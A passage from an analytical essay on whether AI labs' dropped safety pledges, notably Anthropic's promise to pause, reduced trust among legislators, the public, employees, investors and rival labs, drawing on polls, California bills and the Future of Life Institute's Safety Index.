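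Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. The news reports don't estimate the financial cost. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it raised \$81 billion by going public. It is hard to tell why a newly listed share rose on a single day, but the rise gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

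Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would be a normal gap between projects. Nobody outside Anthropic had known about the November start date, so nobody could show that the company had moved it.

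There are good replies to this suspicion. Jacob Young argued in the same discussion that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. Afterimage thought Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for such a small gain unless superintelligence was only months away. This is the same reasoning as the incentive condition with a low δ. RogerDearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is harder to explain as a scheduling accident. METR's staff had already examined Anthropic's data on training compute, and METR could largely settle the question by publishing whether the company's internal plans had shown a November start.

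The delay is better evidence than the September endorsements because Anthropic acted before asking for credit. It also acted alone, which Sacks had challenged it to do and Amodei's plan did not require. But a six-week delay is much less demanding than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which would have lasted until its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic will also decide for itself in January whether security and alignment have improved enough to begin.

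The other companies had done less to act on their endorsements. OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some training, but mainly in response to faults and incidents in its own models. Constantin noted that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. The essay Hassabis endorsed had proposed to limit this kind of progress. Hassabis could fairly reply that he had endorsed a joint effort that did not yet exist.

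Critics who follow Anthropic closely disagreed about how much its sacrifices prove. In October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin had listed conduct that seemed to contradict the company's message, including \$500 billion in deals for computing power and dropping its pause promise. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei described the computing deals as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility, and listed safety decisions that had been commercially expensive. He admitted that some of the other conduct Calvin criticised had been a mistake. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

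Amodei also asked Congress to turn the voluntary steps into law. His proposals include mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a ban on training or releasing models that reach certain danger thresholds without matching safeguards. The ban resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every leading company and the government could enforce it. Proposing it is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it objected only to pausing unilaterally.

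However, a company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. Anthropic's private proposals to legislators would be more informative. Calvin's list included a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. If the next draft Anthropic circulates still overrides state law, legislators will know to judge Anthropic's position by its drafts rather than by the essay.

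## Whether governments, employees, customers and rivals came to trust the labs less

If broken promises damage credibility, the people who deal with the labs should have come to trust them less since 2023. Governments would have replaced pledges with laws and cited broken promises as the reason, recruits would have turned down jobs, and rival labs would have stopped relying on each other's restraint. Some of this happened, but often for reasons other than broken promises.

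### Governments

California replaced voluntary promises with legal duties, but the sponsor of its laws, Senator Scott Wiener, rarely justified them by pointing to a broken promise. In August 2024, his office said SB 1047, his first attempt to regulate the most powerful models, "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. After the governor vetoed the bill, Wiener called the labs' commitments "admirable" but said voluntary ones "are not enforceable and rarely work out well". He was objecting to voluntary commitments in general, not accusing a company of breaking one.

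The case for SB 53 a year later was similar. The legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). It named no company, though xAI's missed deadline and Google's late model card would both have been good examples. Some supporters came closer to citing broken promises. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told a hearing that it would be the first to hold companies accountable to promises they had already made, according to CalMatters. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* mentioned voluntary commitments "that some seem to ignore".

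The promises may even have made the law easier to pass. In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for senators, supporters argue that the bill requires little of large companies compared with what they already do voluntarily. When most companies already keep a promise, legislators can copy it into law without demanding much more of them.

Wiener also trusted some labs more than others. Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025, five months before it dropped its promise to pause. Wiener said at the time that it could be hard to tell where many AI companies would stand on safety issues, but "Never Anthropic", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

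In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading labs for another voluntary agreement, this time to pace development until safety research caught up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Wiener's office, 2026) gives OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra as the reasons, and does not mention any dropped promise. The lawmakers evidently thought a new pledge was worth having, but they wanted third parties to verify it. Wiener had called voluntary commitments unenforceable two years earlier, so their request is weak evidence that his trust had fallen.

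### The public

Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans every year since 2023 how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. After the first two surveys, Bentley-Gallup (2023, 5,458 adults) and Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024, 5,835 adults), the share answering "a lot" or "some" rose in Bentley-Gallup (2025) and fell slightly in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and that the government would regulate it effectively. Pew had also asked both questions in August 2024.

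| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| Have little or no confidence in US companies on AI (Pew Research Center) | – | 59% | – | 59% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | – | 62% | – | 67% |

Trust in businesses that use AI rose during the two years in which OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. But the survey question also covered businesses such as banks and shops, so the answers may reveal little about trust in the labs. Pew's question is more relevant, but its interviews ended on 23 February 2026, the day before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Americans did lose some confidence in the government, the most obvious potential enforcer. However,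 the presidency changed hands between the two surveys, which could explain the drop even if broken promises had no effect.

Polls about particular companies are more useful. The polling firm Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing, and subtracts the share who don't from the share who do. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares the results for April 2025 and April 2026. Google's Gemini gained 6 points and Anthropic 1.4, while OpenAI lost 2.2 and xAI 5.5. If missed deadlines reduced trust, we would expect xAI's fall but not Gemini's rise. About three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, so few could have thought less of it because of a change to its scaling policy.

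People who had heard of Anthropic may have been more impressed by its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which came two days after the policy change and received much more attention. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among America's 100 most visible brands and OpenAI 68th.

Many other things could explain why trust in AI companies fell after October 2025. Laughlin mentions deepfakes, layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and incidents in which chatbots harmed users' mental health or privacy. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Among adults under 30, that share rose by 13 points, while the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

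Politics also affected OpenAI's reputation. In 2024, Republicans rated it only 1 point higher than Democrats did, but by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Americans were also losing trust in institutions that had made no promises about AI. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share who trusted federal information about health care fell from 26% to 16% in two years. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reported that trust in technology companies in general fell 3 points worldwide going into 2026.

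Laughlin found that net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points in the United States over the year to April 2026, but rose by 4.5 points in Germany, 4.6 in Britain and 9.9 in India. OpenAI's record of keeping promises was the same everywhere, so it can't explain the American decline unless Americans had heard much more about it.

### Employees and recruits

OpenAI's safety researchers showed the clearest loss of trust. Several resigned after the company withheld computing power from them, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his equity so that he could criticise it. These people had seen more of the company's conduct than poll respondents had. But they were a small group, and the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal had given them other reasons to leave.

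In his November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei claimed that Anthropic's recruits can also improve other labs. He wrote that once a few recruits had explained which practice made them choose Anthropic, the companies they had turned down became much more interested in that practice "almost without fail". If he is right, labs without such practices know that they are losing talent.

Amodei gave no figures and did not name the companies. He talks mostly to people who accepted Anthropic's offer, so he would hear less from those who turned it down because the company had dropped a promise. Anthropic could test his claim by publishing the share of safety researchers who accepted its offers before and after February 2026. If recruits cared about the promise to pause, that share should have fallen, unless the Pentagon dispute attracted enough other recruits to offset the loss.

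In July 2026, lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government for help with slowing down. They would have had less reason to ask if they had expected their employers to keep a promise to stop.

### Customers and investors

Customers often keep buying from companies they distrust. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and kept rising after trust in AI brands began to fall. In the best example of a customer leaving over a promise, Anthropic *kept* its promise to refuse the Pentagon's terms, the government retaliated, and a business partner then moved some of its work to a rival model.

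It is harder to tell from investors' behavior whether trust has fallen, because dropping a promise can make a company more valuable even if people trust it less. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a promise to pause will eventually force a lab to stop for a year, at a loss of \$50 billion. Dropping the promise adds \$5 billion to the lab's value. If the lab also loses \$2 billion because employees and customers trust it less, its value still rises by \$3 billion. Anthropic therefore showed that investors wanted its shares when it raised \$81 billion by going public nine months after dropping its promise, but not that its credibility was intact.

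### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. It also surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

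| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. The reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also judged that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to what those companies did. It advised Anthropic to bring back its promise to pause and "restore credibility of commitments".

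These experts noticed the retreat, but it hardly affected Anthropic's overall grade. The company had scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), before it dropped the promise. The grade changed little partly because safety frameworks are one of six graded areas. Even a fall from B to C+ there would have lowered the overall score by only about 0.12, which improvements elsewhere could easily offset. The grades also measure how careful a company is now, not whether people should believe its next promise.

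Critics object that the institute campaigns on this issue. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and supported SB 53. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several other reviewers are also seriously worried about advanced AI. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether the most committed campaigners graded more harshly. Mistral also complained that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models.

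This is a good reason not to treat the difference between a C and a D+ as a neutral measurement. It matters less for the finding about Anthropic's pause promise, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of its policy. Campaigners who had always wanted binding laws probably never trusted voluntary promises much, so their criticism in 2026 doesn't show that they had lost trust.

The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the grades partly to create "reputational pressure". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. But the pressure evidently doesn't work on every company. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and its grade fell from D to F.

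### Rival labs

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote about what careless competitors might do in the future. Neither said it had dropped a promise because a competitor had dropped a similar one, though we might expect that explanation if one lab's retreat encourages others.

OpenAI added its escape clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's 2026 retreat, so the order of events doesn't suggest that the retreat started a trend. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote six months before OpenAI's clause. OpenAI could have borrowed the idea, but two labs facing the same competition could also have thought of it independently.

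The labs' calls for a slowdown are better evidence that they don't rely on each other's word. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers applied only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. But a lab would probably want to verify a Chinese competitor's pause even if no American lab had ever broken a promise.

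### Whether there was much credibility to lose

Broken promises may have had little visible effect because well-informed people never believed them. In a 2025 interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Wiener said that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself or make voluntary commitments, explaining, "This is capitalism." Public trust was also already low in May 2023, two months before the first White House commitments, when only about a fifth of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

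In the earlier example of keepers and opportunists, the observer thought half of labs were keepers, and one breach lowered their estimate of the chance that the next promise would be kept from 65% to 47%. An observer who thinks only 5% of labs are keepers would start at about 42% and fall only to 40%. Most polls couldn't reliably detect a two-point change, and it wouldn't change the observer's behavior much. Low initial trust may also explain investors' indifference to missed climate targets.

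Some well-informed people believed the labs. Wiener distrusted the industry as a whole but made an exception for Anthropic, and Amodei's recruits took jobs there partly because of its safety practices. These people had the most trust to lose, but national polls are almost certain to miss them. If 2,000 Americans had taken a job because of a safety promise, a random survey of 5,000 adults would have about a 4% chance of including any of them.
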